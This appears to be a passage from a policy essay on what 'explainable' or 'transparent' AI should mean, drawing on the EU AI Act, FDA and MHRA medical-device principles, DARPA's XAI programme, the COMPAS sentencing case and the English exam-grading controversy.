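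Courts haven't settled the meaning because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. The European Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft the Commission released in May deals mainly with which systems count as high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

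### Medical devices and military systems

American, Canadian and British regulators separated the aims more carefully in their joint principles for machine-learning medical devices, which the MHRA published in Britain as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The FDA's version, which has the same title, defines transparency as how clearly the maker communicates appropriate information about a device, including its performance and, "when available", its logic (information about how the device reached a result).

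Most of the list would satisfy someone who wants assurance. It includes summaries of clinical studies, descriptions of patient groups missing from the data, and instructions for testing the device at a particular hospital. Someone looking for faults would learn the known failure modes and the plans for monitoring, but not necessarily the device's logic, because an opaque device can still follow the principles. The list offers nothing specifically for someone who hopes to make discoveries by studying the model. The regulators include patients in the audience and mention assessing whether an output is "justifiable", which sounds like an entitlement to an explanation. But a patient would learn the basis for her own result only if the maker had it in a form that people could easily understand.

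The regulators also list greater trust in the technology and wider adoption among the benefits of transparency. A maker could achieve both with an explanation that merely persuades people. The principles are nonbinding recommendations.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began a four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that its goal was to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and operators who send out self-driving vehicles.

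*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for researchers who might apply, lists six questions that a user would put to the system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are requests for an explanation. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about reliability, and a detailed test record might answer them better than an explanation would. The last, "How do I correct an error?", is about finding faults, but in the slides success at correcting errors is "extra credit".

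The word "appropriately" was a good choice because it excludes explanations that make people trust a bad system. But the planned experiments couldn't show whether people needed explanations to answer the reliability questions, because no group would receive a table of the system's errors instead. The experiments would compare a system with full explanations, the same system with partial or no explanations, and a standard opaque system.

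On the entitlement account, the programme could have succeeded completely and still done nothing for a person whom an analyst wrongly investigated, because such people weren't among its intended users. Learning about the world from the models wasn't one of its stated aims either. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who were contractors on the programme, describe its purpose differently from DARPA. They say its fundamental goal was to "open the black box" without losing performance, which is one possible means to DARPA's goal.

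### Newman's three domains

Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that explainable AI has disappointed people largely because they expect different things from it. She takes four goals from each of three domains. The engineering goals come from a survey published by a professional body for engineers, the deployment goals from DARPA, and the governance goals from a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Sorting her twelve goals by the four accounts gives this table:

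| Account | Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Ensure efficacy | Characterize strengths and weaknesses; inform future expectations | Promote trust |
| Fault-finding | Improve control; improve performance | | Protect against bias |
| Discovery | Discover information | | |
| Entitlement | | | Enable human agency |
| None of the four | | Explain its rationale; promote human-machine cooperation | Follow regulations and policies |

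Discovery and entitlement each match one goal in one domain. Distrust appears in all three domains, and Newman notes that everyone wants assurance that a system is effective. Engineering mixes three of the accounts, so a company that told its engineers to "make the model explainable" could get three different results.

Two of the goals in the bottom row aren't really reasons for wanting explanations. "Explain its rationale" repeats the request, and following regulations explains why a company provides explanations but not why regulators wanted them. Cooperation is a real aim, but the four accounts don't capture it well. It is closest to Grote's point that a clinician working with a model may make better decisions if they understand it.

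Newman's division also shows whose opinion leads to changes in the system, which the accounts leave out. In engineering it is the engineers' opinion, and in deployment it is the users'. The wider community is considered only in governance.

### Explanations in place of evidence, and the reverse

In 2018 Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, asked an audience to choose between two spaceships. The first has never flown, but comes with exact equations for how it works. Nobody knows how the second flies, but it has passed many tests and flown successfully for years. Communications of the ACM retells the example without giving an answer. A passenger should surely take the second ship. An engineer who has to build a third would rather have the equations, and someone the crew refused to let on board would want to know why. Policies go wrong when they give one of these people what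 another needed.

American law lets explanation take the place of evidence of reliability for some medical software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law removed certain programs from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives one of the conditions: the maker must intend the program to let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on those recommendations. If a program meets all the conditions, its maker can sell it without first showing the FDA that it works.

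This is reasonable for a program that works like a textbook. If it recommends a drug and shows the published guideline behind the recommendation, a doctor can check it as she would check a book, without needing a trial. But a basis that experts can review may still be wrong. Surgeons could review the theory behind radical mastectomy, for example, and it was wrong. And in Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps still followed biased models.

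The FDA limits the exemption in two ways. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. This gives doctors some evidence about reliability, though the FDA doesn't check it before sale. Software for urgent decisions also may not qualify, presumably because nobody has time to review its reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't defined "time critical", though an alert for deteriorating patients seems to be a clear case.

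Developers gain the most from this arrangement. In the National Law Review, lawyers at Katten advise developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest "above all" in labels and interfaces that support independent judgement. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) reports that the latest guidance lets more products reach the market without prior review. Patients may also gain if a useful program arrives sooner, but they bear the risk if it doesn't work, and their doctors have the extra job of checking it.

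The reverse substitution occurred in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge the score because COMPAS's maker kept the formula secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. It pointed out that he could check the answers and records used to produce the score, and cited a New York study that had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. Newman describes the case as a precedent in which neither the lack of explainability nor possible racial bias violated due process, the right to a fair legal procedure.

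The New York study was evidence of how well COMPAS sorts people in general, but it couldn't show why COMPAS had rated Loomis as it did, or whether a court should count the factors behind that rating against anyone. It was also weaker evidence of accuracy in Wisconsin, because its figures came from another state. The court forbade judges to treat the score as decisive and required a warning that nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin.

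The arrangement let the company keep its formula secret and let the state use the score without defending each factor. Newman's other example suggests why institutions may prefer not to defend each factor. Students in England protested in cities across the country after learning that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools. Even if the algorithm had predicted most grades correctly, a strong student at a weak school could have objected to losing marks because of other people's results.

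Both substitutions are easier to spot if each aim has its own question and its own evidence:

| Aim | Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that doesn't | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance (distrust account) | Will it work here? | A trial under the conditions of use, with separate error rates for different groups | A plausible account of one output | The developer, with an independent tester |
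| Fault-finding | What is it getting wrong, and why? | A suspected cause, confirmed by changing the input or the model and running it again | Average accuracy, or a heat map that nobody follows up | The developer's engineers, and auditors with access to the model |
| Discovery | What has it found out about the world? | New data or experiments that confirm the pattern without using the model | A faithful description of the model | Researchers, preferably with no stake in the model |
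| Entitlement | Why did you refuse me, and was that fair? | The actual grounds, what would have changed the result, and a justification of the rule | Average accuracy, or a reason chosen because it sounds acceptable | The organisation that made the decision, with a court or regulator able to check |

### The case for a broad word

Legislators might still do well to leave "transparency" broad, because one requirement can serve several aims. A published interpretable model, for instance, helps both engineers looking for faults and applicants who want reasons. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* includes a sample card that could also help both groups. From it, a rejected borrower learns that she should raise her savings to 100 marks, that any larger amount would also do as long as she doesn't open a current account, and that changing jobs might alter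 the result. This gives her advice she can rely on. To write the card, the bank has to find out where its model's answers stop holding, and its engineers might well question why a current account should matter.

A law is a kind of specification, so it can be incomplete in the way Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. If the AI Act had required only an AUC of 0.8, a model with the asthma fault could have met it. A broad duty can cover problems that nobody foresaw when the law was written. It may also attract more backers, since engineers, generals and consumer groups can all support "explainable AI", even if none of them could get a narrower law passed alone.

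At first, the company that has to comply with a broad duty usually decides what it means in practice, and it has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading. Nannini and colleagues warn that vague terms allow "ethics-washing", in which a company advertises its principles without changing much. A broad duty can also encourage the first substitution. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that requiring explanations of opaque medical systems at present means requiring post-hoc ones, because no other kind is available. The makers would then have to produce something that may reassure doctors without making the system any safer.

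The argument about coalitions is also weaker than it looks. The EU put information for deployers in Article 13 and explanations for affected people in Article 86 of the same Act, so the Act's supporters evidently didn't need one provision to serve everyone. The medical regulators likewise kept the broad word "transparency" but listed performance and logic separately under it.

So legislators can keep the broad word in a law's title and statement of purpose, but each duty should name who receives the information and what question it must answer. Meeting one duty shouldn't excuse a company from another. Under that rule, the maker of a decision-support program could still get credit for showing doctors the program's reasoning, but would also have to show someone the program's error rate.
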